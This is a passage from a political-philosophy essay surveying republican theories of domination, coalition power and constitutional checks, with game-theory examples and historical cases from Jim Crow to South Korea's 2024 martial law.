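The new position is also hard to reconcile with the 1997 argument. Neighbours who ostracise a landlord are punishing him on their own judgement. If private retaliation is arbitrary interference when one farmer does it, it is not obvious why it should be harmless when the whole village does. One possible answer is that, under a widely shared norm, the landlord knows in advance what he must not do, and people other than the victim decide whether he has done it. This removes part of Locke's complaint. But a village can be prejudiced, and people who care about esteem care mainly about the esteem of their own circle. Social norms also do very little for a wife whose husband beats her while his neighbours mildly disapprove.

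The distinction between defining and defending liberties still gives matched power a larger role than it had in 1997. A rule that divided the stream equally would help the two farmers even if no officer enforced it. Both could measure the water, and the downstream farmer could no longer close the road over a shortage that her neighbour had not caused. Each would still rely on retaliation, but they would have far less to disagree about.

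### States with no authority above them

States are in much the same position as these farmers. They have laws in the form of treaties, but no world government to enforce them. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit assumes that states will continue to exist and asks how their peoples could avoid domination. He considers threats from other states, private bodies such as multinational corporations, and international agencies.

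Pettit recommends two remedies against stronger states. International agencies and forums can give states a place to settle disputes by appealing to considerations that all of them accept. Weaker states can also combine to resist a state that none of them could resist alone. This second remedy is reciprocal power, which Pettit had found inadequate between individuals.

Suppose a large state would gain 4 by bullying a small one, and each of five small states can impose a loss of 1 on it through tariffs. None of them can deter it alone. If all five are certain to act together, the large state would lose 5 and has reason to hold back. But it can offer one member a favourable trade deal to stay out of the dispute. The remaining four can then impose a loss of only 4, which doesn't exceed the gain. A coalition without binding rules may therefore be weakest when a member needs its protection.

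The European Union has such rules, and its response to Chinese pressure on Lithuania suggests what they add. After Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open a representative office in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods. The Union opened a case at the World Trade Organization but later let it lapse. In 2023 it adopted a law, the anti-coercion instrument, that allows it to retaliate on behalf of a member under economic pressure. Ministers from all the member states decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred, so the member under pressure does not decide alone, and one government that has been offered a good deal cannot block the decision. China has no vote, so from its side the Union is still a judge in its own case.

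Pettit's concern is for the people inside the states. In 2026 he writes that he is happy to assume that if the domination of a collective matters, it matters because of its effect on the individuals within it. This explains why the 2010 article concentrates on peoples whose states represent them. A coalition that shielded a dictator from foreign pressure might only make his subjects easier to dominate. Kolodny would describe the problem differently. He thinks that only individual human beings can be one another's superiors or inferiors, so a small country can be under a large one's power without being subordinated to it.

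Cécile Laborde raises a different objection in *Republicanism and Global Justice* (2010), arguing that domination across borders can be systemic as well as exercised by one agent over another. Even when nobody is threatening them, poor countries may depend on rules of trade and finance that richer countries shaped. A coalition that can deter an invasion or a trade embargo does little about this dependence, because there is no particular attack to deter.

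Pettit could answer that states wrote those rules and can rewrite them, and that poor countries bargain better as a bloc. That answer is reasonable, but the bloc needs a forum where its votes or refusals affect the outcome, and the strongest states can often move negotiations elsewhere. Pettit does not propose a world state to stop them, so he has to accept that countries remain exposed to one another in much the way he treated in 1997 as a reason for putting individuals under a common authority.

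## What stops the protecting authority from dominating?

Unlike states, citizens of the same country live under a common authority. If it can protect each of them from everyone else, it can also interfere with any of them. For example, police who can arrest any burglar can also arrest any journalist. Something therefore has to restrain the state, and that restraint has to keep working even when the people in office want to remove it.

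In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) argues that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in controlling the people in power. In the chapter *Political legitimacy* (2012), he calls a state that meets this condition legitimate and separates legitimacy from social justice, which concerns relations among citizens. A legitimate state may still adopt misguided policies.

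### What equal control requires

In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba points to Pettit's definition of control, on which people control a result only if they influence the process and use that influence to push it in a particular direction. A heckler who flusters a minister into changing her speech influences the speech but does not control it.

In *Democratic control*, another chapter of the 2012 book, Pettit requires the people's influence to be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious. It is individualized if each person can contest what the government does, and efficacious if electoral pressures and private lobbies do not distort it. The most demanding requirement is that it be unconditioned. It would not be if the government could cancel any election it expected to lose, because citizens would then vote only by its permission. To prevent this, Pettit relies on the "resistive character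 of the citizenry", which means that the government must expect trouble if it tries to take people's influence away.

Critics object that a people able to cause such trouble could also dominate its own members, but Pettit (2019) holds in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that citizens of a legitimate state should contest its laws only within the system. They can still vote, go to court, use the media, demonstrate and engage in civil disobedience, openly breaking a law and accepting the punishment. If the state is illegitimate, they may try to replace the regime, provided this would not do unacceptable harm.

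In his 2026 paper, Pettit describes three powers that citizens have to take from the state. The first is corralling power, which lets the state stop people from leaving. A constitutional ban on closing the borders to those who want to leave deals with this. The second is discriminatory power, which lets the state treat like cases differently, and the rule of law deals with that. The third is discretionary power, which lets the state impose whatever uniform laws it likes. It is harder to remove because every government needs some discretion. Pettit's test is whether people who lose out have good reason to think that it was just tough luck. If the government builds a prison near their homes, they should be able to attribute this to the proper working of a system in which they have an equal share, not to officials' hostility.

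An official's hostility does not matter if the system would have chosen the same site anyway. Residents will find that hard to establish for a single prison, but they can learn more from a series of decisions. If ten districts are equally suitable and a fair procedure picks one at random each time, a given district has a one in a thousand chance of getting the prison, the landfill and the bus depot. A poor district that gets all three has reason to doubt that it was just unlucky.

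### Controls that people seldom use

Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, sorts the means of popular control into disciplinary, contestatory and selectional ones. All three could apply to the prison:

- Disciplinary controls limit how the minister may decide. The law might require her to judge every district by the same published criteria and to give reasons for her choice.
- Contestatory controls let people challenge the decision. Residents might sue, march through the capital or take their case to an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the government.
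- Selectional controls concern who holds office. Voters can remove the government at the next election, and an open procedure for appointing judges gives them some indirect control over who hears the residents' case.

Citizens apply some of these controls themselves and rely on intermediaries, such as the ombudsman, to apply others. But Pettit thinks the controls matter most when nobody is applying them. If residents can clearly take the minister to court, she may drop a site she chose out of spite before anyone complains. Pettit calls this standby or virtual control. Here the citizens have the doorkeeper's role.

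Standby control is hard to distinguish from no control. When citizens don't challenge their government, they may be satisfied and able to stop it if they wished, or frightened and unable to. Pettit therefore requires that people be "manifestly" able to use their controls, and the best evidence that they can is that they sometimes do. If a court has never ruled against a minister, for example, the next minister has little reason to worry that it will.

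Dzoba doubts that Pettit's institutions give ordinary citizens enough power. Legislators have power that comes with their positions, and a citizen with one vote every few years has no comparable power. Dzoba wants citizens to have institutional resources of their own for checking officials and affecting legislation directly. Pettit's 2024 paper partly meets this demand by suggesting that citizens could initiate referendums on the constitutional framework, with protection against lobbying. Citizens would still depend on legislators for everyday laws, through which most people deal with the state.

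### Why would the powerful obey?

Even extensive controls work only if officials respect them. An election removes a president only if he leaves after losing. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why powerful people ever comply with such constraints. For example, why would a popular president obey a constitution that forbids him to fight a war in the way he wants, when he and most of the country believe the war is vital?

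Lawyers usually answer that the courts would stop the protecting authority. Levinson points out that this leaves unexplained why people with money and guns obey "people armed only with gavels", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson. Thomas Hobbes raised the same doubt in 1651, arguing that a sovereign who can repeal any law can free himself from the laws that trouble him, so a promise he makes only to himself does not bind him.

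James Madison, a main designer of the American constitution, worried that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers", since real power lay with the majority. He predicted that if a rebellion alarmed the public enough, no written prohibition would prevent the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. Abraham Lincoln suspended it in 1861, at the start of the Civil War. Madison hoped instead to protect rights by giving decisions to people whose interests would lead them to uphold constitutional values. But as Levinson notes, he never explained why rules about who decides would last longer than rules about what they may decide. A majority strong enough to ignore a bill of rights might also ignore the legislature.

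Levinson thinks political institutions can become entrenched, so that even people who lose under them have reasons to keep them. For instance, a party that has spent decades learning to win elections would waste much of that effort by backing a coup after one defeat. This explains why many people might want a constitution to survive, but not yet how they would stop a ruler who set out to break it, because each might prefer to let someone else take the risk.

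The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that subjects can bring down a despot by withholding the taxes and obedience he depends on. Pettit calls this a fallacy. Subjects obey because each expects the others to obey, and they have no plan that would let each expect the others to stop.

### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, works out what such a plan would have to achieve. He treats defending citizens' rights as a coordination problem, in which limits on a ruler last only if respecting them is in the ruler's own interest.

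Some invented numbers show how this works. A ruler wants to take 3 from one of two groups, A and B. Each group can resist or give way, and resisting costs 1. If both resist, the seizure fails and the ruler loses office. If only one resists, he keeps the money and the office. When he picks B, the results for the two groups are:

| | B resists | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 1, B loses 3 |
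| **A gives way** | A loses nothing, B loses 4 | A loses nothing, B loses 3 |

B is better off resisting if A joins in, but worse off if A does not. With these numbers, B should resist if it thinks the chance that A will help is greater than one in three. But A gains nothing today by helping, since the ruler has left it alone. If A thinks only about today, it will give way. B will expect this and give way too, and the ruler will take his 3 without resistance.

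A may still help if it thinks about next year. Suppose B will defend A next year only if A defends B now, and A has an even chance of being the next target. If A gives way, it saves 1 today but can expect to lose 1.5 next year (half of 3). If it resists, it loses 1 and keeps its ally. Looking one year ahead, A should resist if its chance of being the next target is above one in three.

The ruler can change this calculation by sharing the money. Suppose he gives A 1 out of the 3 whenever he robs B. If A has an even chance of being robbed next, it gains 1 today by giving way and expects to lose 1 next year, when it will either lose 3 or receive another 1. Its expected total is zero, whereas resisting would cost it 1, so A takes the money. It would resist only if its chance of being robbed next were above three in four. This tactic, known as divide and rule, can work even when both groups would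 be better off under a ruler who robbed neither.

A shared rule helps because each group has to know when the other will act. If B regards a new tax as robbery but A regards it as an ordinary tax, B will resist alone and lose 4. A constitution can settle in advance what counts as robbery. The line does not have to be in the ideal place, as long as both groups can see when the ruler has crossed it and expect each other to respond. Resistance does not have to be certain either. If the ruler would lose 12 by being removed from office, any chance of joint resistance above one in five is enough to deter him. He then leaves both groups alone, and the limit holds without either group having to resist. This provides the explanation that Pettit's idea of standby control needs.

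Weingast applies his argument to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories, who generally backed the crown, had supported the Stuart kings' attacks on the Whigs, who wanted to limit royal power. When James II turned on the Tories too, leaders of both parties together invited William of Orange to invade. The settlement that followed included a declaration of things no king was allowed to do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. The next king therefore faced two parties that had recently resisted a king together and now had a list of royal acts that would be grounds for doing so again.

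### Refusal as a form of power

If this is right, constitutional constraint depends on the countervailing power it was supposed to make unnecessary, because it relies on many people each having the power to refuse a ruler. A constitution can help these people coordinate their refusals, but it cannot give them the power to refuse.

People can restrain a ruler without being nearly as powerful as the state, because he needs thousands of clerks, soldiers and judges, and each can refuse to work or work very slowly. This restrains him only while he needs them, and AI systems able to do their jobs could change that. It also protects people unevenly, since those whose work or money the ruler needs can protect themselves to some extent, while everyone else depends on their help.

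The American South under Jim Crow shows that a constitutional rule can fail to protect people when others do not defend them. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade the states to deny anyone the vote because of race, and it was clear enough that everyone could see when a state broke it. Southern states nevertheless kept most Black citizens from voting for much of the following century. In the terms of the model, most white voters shared in the gains from this exclusion and saw little chance of being the next victims, so they did not come to their neighbours' defence despite the amendment.

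A group's power to refuse a ruler can itself depend on public authority. Members may be tempted to make private deals with the ruler, and the group needs a way to punish those who do. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) describes elites who have to deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors in their own ranks. This dependence would make it difficult to build countervailing power first and add a government later.

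### Habit, legitimacy and professional norms

Many political scientists would find this picture too calculating, since most officials do not routinely consider whether a coup would succeed. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argued in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that democracies depend heavily on unwritten norms, under which politicians accept their rivals as legitimate and refrain from using their legal powers to the full. The psychologist Tom Tyler had earlier found, in a study of Chicago residents, that whether people saw the authorities as legitimate explained their obedience to the law better than their fear of punishment did. Tyler studied everyday offences such as illegal parking and shoplifting, and a president faces larger temptations. But presidents rely on subordinates, whose obedience may well depend on legitimacy in the way Tyler found.

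Gillian Hadfield and Weingast take the other side in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), tracing law to ordinary citizens who punish offenders without central direction. They object to accounts that assume people are already disposed to obey. They point to two decades of largely failed attempts to build the rule of law in poor and transition countries. Those failures are evidence against the view that a stable government and a set of rules are enough. But most of these countries lacked both coordination among citizens and a professional culture among judges and police, so the failures don't show which absence was responsible.

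South Korea is a better test. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members ask him to. Crowds gathered at the gates, some legislators climbed the fence, and staff piled up furniture to slow down the soldiers inside. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and he agreed to lift it before dawn.

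Much of this fits Weingast. The constitution gave everyone the same simple goal of getting 151 members into one room. But the vote would have achieved little if the soldiers had cleared the building first. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it attributed the Assembly's quick decision both to citizens' resistance and to the reluctance with which soldiers and police carried out their orders. That reluctance came before the vote, when nobody could know which side would win, so professional norms probably explain part of it.

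Even so, these norms were backed by sanctions. In 1996, South Korean courts convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, for their part in the 1979 coup and the killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980. Both were later pardoned, but an officer in 2024 had reason to think that obeying an unlawful order could lead to prison. Professional norms also did not stop the operation from starting. Police closed the gates, and special forces broke windows to get in.

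What happened next is easier to explain by changing expectations than by norms. The opposition held 192 seats and needed 200 votes to impeach Yoon. On 7 December most of Yoon's party walked out and the attempt failed. A week later, after large protests, a second motion passed with 204 votes, so at least 12 members of his party must have supported it. In early January, Yoon's security guards formed a human wall and turned back investigators who had come to arrest him. Twelve days later the investigators returned with far more police, and most of the guards let them through. The guards' training and sense of duty can hardly have changed in that time, but their chief had resigned, the police had threatened to arrest anyone who got in the way, and each guard had less reason to expect his colleagues to keep resisting.

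Republicans have a further reason not to rely on norms alone, since soldiers who hold their fire only out of decency are like kindly masters, who still dominate the people they treat well. But if others can enforce the norm, through a court martial or the contempt of a soldier's comrades, the norm is itself part of the dispersed power that restrains the ruler.

Yoon made resistance easier by breaking the rules in one night on live television. Hungary's government took a slower route after it won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. It passed a new constitution without the opposition's support and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. Its majority let it do both through legal procedures, and its voters could regard each step as ordinary politics. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled against the retirement law in November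 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the vacancies.

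## Can people who are weak alone dominate together?

The crowds and legislators who stopped Yoon succeeded because they acted together. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this kind of power leaves everyone unfree. If citizens can combine against a government, which is far stronger than any of them, they can combine even more easily against a single person. A theory that counts unused power as domination then seems to imply that everyone is always dominated.

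### Three masters and a well

Simpson begins with a slave who has three masters. No single master can interfere with him, but any two acting together can. In the case called Nearly Coordinated Masters, one master is ready to attack, and the other two are kind and refuse to help. If either kind master changed his mind, the attack would go ahead, so Simpson concludes that each kind master dominates the slave. Oddly, the hostile master does not, because he needs a partner and neither of the others is willing.

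In Non-Coordinating Masters, all three masters are kind. Simpson thinks they still dominate the slave, but now jointly. Two masters would have to turn against him instead of one, but he would still be wise to ingratiate himself with all of them. Pettit himself treats the need to ingratiate oneself with the powerful as a sign of unfreedom.

Simpson's more realistic example is a Dalit, at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, who takes water from a village well that the upper castes also use. He is young and strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off any lone attacker. But if an angry Brahmin, from the highest caste, looks for someone to join an attack, the Dalit depends on the bystanders to refuse.

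Suppose every villager has come to reject caste, and the Dalit pumps his water without a thought of danger. Only the villagers' moral convictions protect him, and Pettit holds that a master's convictions do not free his slave. By that standard the Dalit is still unfree, and so are kings and generals, since enough people could always combine against them too.

### The power to do something together

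Pettit could reply that domination requires one agent who can interfere at will. Simpson borrows a test for this from Niko Kolodny, who proposed it on the republicans' behalf without endorsing it. On this test, B has power over A if B would interfere with A if B wanted to, with everything else held fixed, including what everyone else wants. When all three masters are kind, none of them has this power, but when one is hostile, each kind master has it, because if he changed his mind there would be two masters willing to interfere, which is enough.

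Simpson objects that this test misses powers that people hold only as a group. Holidaymakers on a beach may be able to save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain, although none of them could save him alone. They have that power even before they link arms. Citizens have a similar power to overthrow a government, and Pettit needs this power to explain why the state does not dominate them. Simpson therefore adds a second test, which a group meets when its members would succeed if they all wanted to interfere by coordinating. The three kind masters meet this test.

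His argument against Pettit then has five steps:

1. A person is free only if nobody, alone or with others, has an uncontrolled power to interfere with him. Self-restraint does not count as control.
2. The state has such a power over its citizens unless they can stop it.
3. Citizens can stop it only by acting together, so people who could organise, but have not yet done so, must already have real power.
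4. Any other set of people who could gang up on someone must then have real power too.
5. Nothing but self-restraint reliably stops them all from using it, because whoever might protect the victim could also join in.

Giving the victim an equal say in the group does not protect them, because a gang member can have as much influence as every other member and still be the one the gang decides to attack.

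Dowding (2011), in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, had already named this difficulty the coalition problem. Some coalition could always dominate any given person, so it seems that nobody can have republican freedom. Dowding describes Pettit's "simple solution" that only actual coalitions dominate. This fits the 1996 article, in which an unorganised crowd has only virtual domination.

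The simple solution rejects the fourth step, but this seems to require rejecting the third as well. If unorganised crowds have no power, neither do citizens living quietly under a decent government. Dowding adds that, under this solution, domination depends on people's dispositions and what they expect of one another, as well as on institutions.

### When a crowd has power

Lovett and Pettit try to keep the third step while rejecting the fourth. They distinguish three kinds of collections of people. Shoppers whose separate purchases push up a price are a multitude. A company is a group agent, because it has procedures for forming judgements and pursuing aims in many situations. People who join a consumer boycott are a team, which coordinates for a limited purpose and has no standing way to decide anything else. Lovett and Pettit also classify the citizens who control a state as a team.

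A team that has not yet formed has power only if each potential member is in a position to know that the others are willing, that they know he is willing, and so on. The potential members must also have an obvious plan, or at least an obvious way to make one. Lovett and Pettit call a group that lacks only a shared wish a "capable" team, and such a team can dominate.

Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her if they worked together. Suppose that two of them want to attack her. Neither knows about the other, they have no agreed time or place, and asking a neighbour to help with a mugging is risky, so they are not yet able to attack her together, though they might become able to. By contrast, when a Black customer entered a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, each white customer might know that the others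 would back him if he ordered the newcomer out. The white customers then dominated the Black customer even if they let him drink his coffee in peace.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, model this as a game much like the one between a ruler's two potential victims. With the same numbers, two people would each gain 3 if they stopped a third from doing something, and each would lose 1 by trying. They succeed only if both try. Again, each should act only if he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will. If each is sure that the other won't act, neither does, however much they want to interfere. In larger groups, each member may also leave the work to the rest.

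Ingham and Lovett therefore hold that a group is able to interfere only if its members would actually do so when they all wanted to strongly enough. If everyone in the village believes that everyone else rejects caste, a villager who secretly comes to support it will expect no help and do nothing. Even if all of them secretly came to support it, none would act, so the group is not able to interfere with the Dalit. But if people in the area generally enforce caste rules, and everyone knows it, the villagers dominate the Dalit even on a day when those at the well happen to be people who don't enforce them.

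Some groups can coordinate but have strong reasons not to. Ingham and Lovett call a motive "ignorable" if nobody would behave differently were it common knowledge that the person lacks it. Few people would change their plans on learning that a flatmate is not prepared to go to prison to keep them indoors. But suppose the law lets a husband stop his wife from working. Even if she is certain that he never would, employers may not know this and may not bother to recruit her. They would act differently if it were common knowledge, so his motive is not ignorable and his power still counts. The same test applies to a group's combined motives.

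### What the replies leave standing

Lovett and Pettit are right to reject the fourth step. Simpson says a group's members must be able to coordinate, but he treats this as easy, and among strangers it usually isn't. Domination can therefore be escaped. His three masters are a harder case, because they could probably reach an agreement easily. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may have good reason to fear them, but they say his fear concerns the probability that the masters will become able to interfere, not an ability they already have.

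That draws a fine line between men who have agreed on a signal and men who could agree on one by the end of the meal. It would be more natural to say that a group comes closer to dominating someone the less it needs to start acting. Pettit already allows domination to vary in intensity, so he could accept this with little change to his view.

Kolodny attacks the awareness condition. According to Pettit, Kolodny argues that people's ignorance of their combined strength hardly counts as an external constraint on them, and that they are likely to discover that strength. Pettit replies that this shows only that domination is likely to arise later. But the Dalit's protection is fragile if every villager could learn from one shout at the well that the others have changed their minds too.

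His protection also depends on the villagers' decency. A villager with a grudge holds back because he expects his neighbours to be appalled, but no such external check applies to all the villagers together. Simpson concludes that freedom requires civic virtue, meaning that people must restrain themselves from joining attacks on others. That conclusion still stands even though his impossibility argument fails. Ingham and Lovett themselves rely on citizens who care enough about the law to help defend it.

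The reply about citizens and the state is less convincing when applied to minorities. Lovett and Pettit argue that the norms and civic groups that help people resist a government would make it harder for them to attack a *random* individual. But mobs rarely choose their victims at random. White Southerners under Jim Crow had newspapers, churches and political clubs that they could use to organise against a governor or their Black neighbours.

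In 2026, Pettit tried to answer this kind of worry by distinguishing collectives that make plans from those that can only follow plans they already have. A town council can decide how to respond to a new danger, whereas the lifeguards it hires have set responses to a few emergencies. Pettit thinks the people are like the lifeguards, because a constitution gives them plans for electing and challenging a government but none for persecuting one of their members. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but that doesn't make them able to attack cyclists together.

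Kolodny replies that the people could stop restraining the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit thinks this repeats La Boétie's mistake, because people can have a plan for restraining the state without having a plan to stop restraining it.

However, an election can let people who are weak alone act together. Voters do not need to conspire to choose a party that promises to persecute a minority. In a 2009 referendum, 57.5 per cent of Swiss voters supported a ban on building minarets, although the country had only four. The referendum gave them the question, the date and a way of combining their votes. Pettit could say that a better constitution would keep such questions off the ballot, but then somebody must have the power to exclude them. Ingham and Lovett acknowledge that popular control moves discretion from officials to majorities without removing it, and they leave open whether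 a majority's discretion is a form of domination.

In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) thinks such puzzles arise because the worry about domination is an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns. People want protection from invasion, and they do not want to rank below others in a social hierarchy. Separating these concerns makes some of the cases easier to describe. The jogger mainly needs to be safe, whereas the Black customer would have a complaint about his status even if he were certain that nobody would touch him. Coalitions remain just as important, since people can combine both to injure someone and to keep him in an inferior position.

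### Making some groups harder to form than others

People with equal individual power can still be dominated by coalitions. In a village of 100 equally strong people, each person faces 4,851 pairs of neighbours, any of which might overpower him. Equalising strength may even make the strongest villager less secure, if he could previously fight off two attackers at once. A constitutional authority can deter most pairs, but its police, judges and voters can also combine, and no higher authority exists to deter them. How well either remedy works therefore depends on how hard it is to form a coalition.

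The law can make harmful coalitions harder to form. Ingham and Lovett observe that a ban on collusion stops the firms in a market from solving their coordination problem, though all of them could still cut output and raise the price. Since 1993, the American government has offered immunity to the first company that confesses to a cartel before an investigation begins, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. In the two-person example, this kind of distrust could push the expected chance of cooperation below one in three. Conspiracy laws similarly make it dangerous to propose a crime to someone who might report it.

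But citizens resisting a ruler face the same calculation as a mob. If a new technology cut the cost of taking part from 1 to 0.3, the threshold would fall from one in three to one in ten for both. The ruler would have more reason to respect people's rights, but unpopular people would also have more to fear from their neighbours.

Mobile phones seem to have helped people in Africa organise both protest and violence. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei's *Liberation Technology* (2020) found that phones increased protests during economic downturns. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach's *Technology and Collective Action* (2013) found that phone coverage made violent conflict more likely. In India in 2018, mobs killed about two dozen people after rumours of child kidnapping spread on WhatsApp. In response, WhatsApp limited users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. The limit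 slowed the rumours, but it would also slow a call to a peaceful march.

Making coordination harder affects large groups more than small ones, because a small group can often meet in person. When Myanmar's generals seized power in February 2021, they cut phone and internet connections. They could still talk in a single room, but with those connections cut, millions of citizens had to find out whether enough others would resist with them.

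## What does the separation of powers add, and whom does it protect?

Millions of citizens need a signal before they can resist a ruler together, but a legislature or a court can act without one because its members already know one another, have somewhere to meet and have rules for reaching a decision. The separation of powers assigns making laws, carrying them out and judging cases to different bodies with different members, and gives each body some means of stopping the others. This combines the two routes out of domination, since the rival bodies hold countervailing power over one another and a constitution gives them that power.

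### From Polybius to Montesquieu

The Greek historian Polybius came to Rome as a hostage in 167 BC and concluded that the Romans had the best of all constitutions. In *The Histories*, he explains how each part of the state could obstruct the others. The Senate could leave a consul's army without food, clothing or pay, and the people could reject any peace he negotiated, even though he seemed to have absolute power in the field. A single tribune, an official who defended ordinary citizens, could stop the Senate from meeting. The people hesitated to defy the Senate because it controlled public contracts and its members judged most major civil cases.

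A republican should not count this last check among the system's strengths, although Polybius did. Citizens who keep quiet because a senator may judge their next lawsuit behave like a slave who studies his master's moods. A check can spread domination as well as limit it, depending on who holds it and over whom.

Montesquieu gave the separation of powers its modern form in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He wrote that anyone with power tends to abuse it, so "power should be a check to power". His model was England, where a new law needed the agreement of the king and both houses of Parliament. He wanted judges to be separate from all three, because a judge who also made the laws could do what he liked with anyone who came before him.

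### Madison's design

Opponents of the American constitution drafted in 1787 complained that it blended the powers Montesquieu wanted to separate. Madison replied in *The Federalist 47* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the constitution, that they had misread him. The English king could veto laws and appoint judges, but he could not make a law alone or try a case. Madison concluded that Montesquieu must have meant only that whoever holds the whole of one power should not hold the whole of another. The American states had not kept the powers apart either. Maryland's constitution declared that they should be "forever separate and distinct" but let the legislature choose the governor.

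Complete separation is also unworkable. Kavanagh, in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers*, points out that courts make their own rules of procedure, executives write regulations and legislatures settle disputes about contempt. A body that did only its own work could not check the work of others. For example, a president who can veto a bill takes part in making laws, and a senate that can reject a judge takes part in choosing judges.

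In *The Federalist 48*, Madison argues from the experience of two states that writing down the limits of each office is not enough. Virginia's constitution clearly separated the powers, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that they had all ended up with the legislature. Judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their living, so they were unlikely to resist. Jefferson thought the number of legislators was no protection, since "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". In Pennsylvania, an official review found that the legislature had changed judges' salaries, which the constitution forbade, and had decided cases that belonged to the courts.

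In *The Federalist 51*, Madison proposed giving the members of each branch both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. The means include a veto, secure pay and separate election. The motive is ambition, which "must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who enjoys power will defend the Senate's powers because they are his own. This appeals to republicans because nobody has to rely on a ruler's good nature.

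Madison thought the legislature would naturally have the most power, so he wanted to divide it into two houses that had as little as possible to do with each other. The president would be weaker and needed a veto. But Madison doubted that an absolute veto would be safe or sufficient, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. The constitution lets two-thirds of both houses override a veto.

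Madison also had an answer to the coalition problem. He thought that in a large country with many interests and religious sects, a majority would rarely unite for an unjust purpose, and that dividing power between the states and the national government would give people a second layer of protection. But size and diversity make good coalitions harder to form as well as bad ones. Madison's solution also did little for Black Southerners under Jim Crow, because the white voters of a single state could exclude them without a national majority.

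### One law and four checks

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance to millions of Americans, shows how the checks work in practice. The bill had to pass both houses of Congress. In the Senate, a minority could also hold it up through the filibuster unless 60 of the 100 senators voted to end the debate. The Democrats had exactly 60 votes in late 2009, so each of their senators could demand concessions in return for their vote. Joe Lieberman refused to support a bill that created a public insurance plan, and the Democrats dropped the plan.

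The Supreme Court upheld most of the law in 2012. But it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's money for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, if the state refused to extend the programme to more people. Ten states have still not extended it.

Congress next used its control of spending. The law had promised to compensate insurers that lost money on the new policies. In 2014 Republicans added a clause to a spending act that stopped the government from using other funds to pay them. In 2020 the Supreme Court ordered the government to pay about $12 billion, but by then many of the new non-profit insurers had closed.

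The presidential veto, by contrast, saved the law. After Republicans won control of both houses, they passed a bill to repeal its main parts, and President Barack Obama vetoed the bill in January 2016. The House vote to override the veto, 241 to 186, fell well short of the required two-thirds.

Each of these checks was a power to refuse. Lieberman, the judges and the president could not have written a health law alone, and refusing took far fewer people than passing the law.

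### Does a state need a single sovereign?

Jean Bodin, a French jurist, argued in 1576 that a state cannot divide its highest power. He was writing four years after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre, when France seemed close to religious civil war. He reasoned that laws are commands and that a command needs a commander. Several commanders might contradict one another, so there must be only one, either a monarch or an assembly that decides by majority vote. Because this sovereign is the source of the law, neither the law nor any other power within the state can bind it.

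Hobbes adopted the argument. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, he lists "want of absolute power" first among the diseases of a state and compares a mixed government to a man with another man growing out of each side of him.

Pettit accepts that a state needs a final source of law but denies that any one part of the state has to be that source. He borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who has seen all the Oxford colleges and then asks to see the university. The colleges together make up the university by following common rules for admitting students and granting degrees. In the same way, Pettit argues, the sovereign is the whole organised system of voters, legislators, officials and courts, as long as their rules lead to a reasonably coherent body of law.

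Pettit's reply answers Bodin's claim that divided power is impossible. An act that has passed both houses and received the president's signature is a single command, however many people took part in making it. The reply is less useful when the parts of government disagree about the rules themselves. In 1642, Charles I and the English Parliament both claimed the right to command the militia, and no rule they both accepted could settle the question. Hobbes blamed the civil war that followed on the belief that sovereign power could be divided.

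A constitution can reduce this danger by including a way to break a deadlock. In 1975 the Australian Senate withheld the money that Gough Whitlam's government needed to keep running. The governor-general, the Queen's unelected representative, dismissed Whitlam and called an election for both houses, which the opposition won. Australians still argue about the dismissal, but Whitlam's party accepted the election result and the state kept working. The governor-general had a great deal of power for a month, but he could not have kept his chosen prime minister in office against the voters. He therefore does not seem to have been the real sovereign, though Hobbes could argue that he was.

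### Officials who put their party first

Madison assumed that politicians would identify with the offices they held. Levinson and another law professor, Richard Pildes, argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that they identify mainly with their parties. A senator from the president's party gains when he succeeds and may lose her seat if she helps to humiliate him. According to NYU Law's account of the article, *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, a single party has controlled the American government more often than not since 1832. If Levinson and Pildes are right, Congress has had little reason to check the president for most of that time.

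They did not expect the courts to make up for this. Judges usually uphold what a president does if Congress has authorised it or quietly gone along with it, so strong judicial review may be possible "only when least necessary". New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* made a similar argument during Donald Trump's first term. It noted that the Supreme Court had approved his travel ban, and asked whether anyone expected a court with more conservative judges to challenge him.

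Trump's second term has tested this. In 2025 and 2026, Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine Supreme Court justices.

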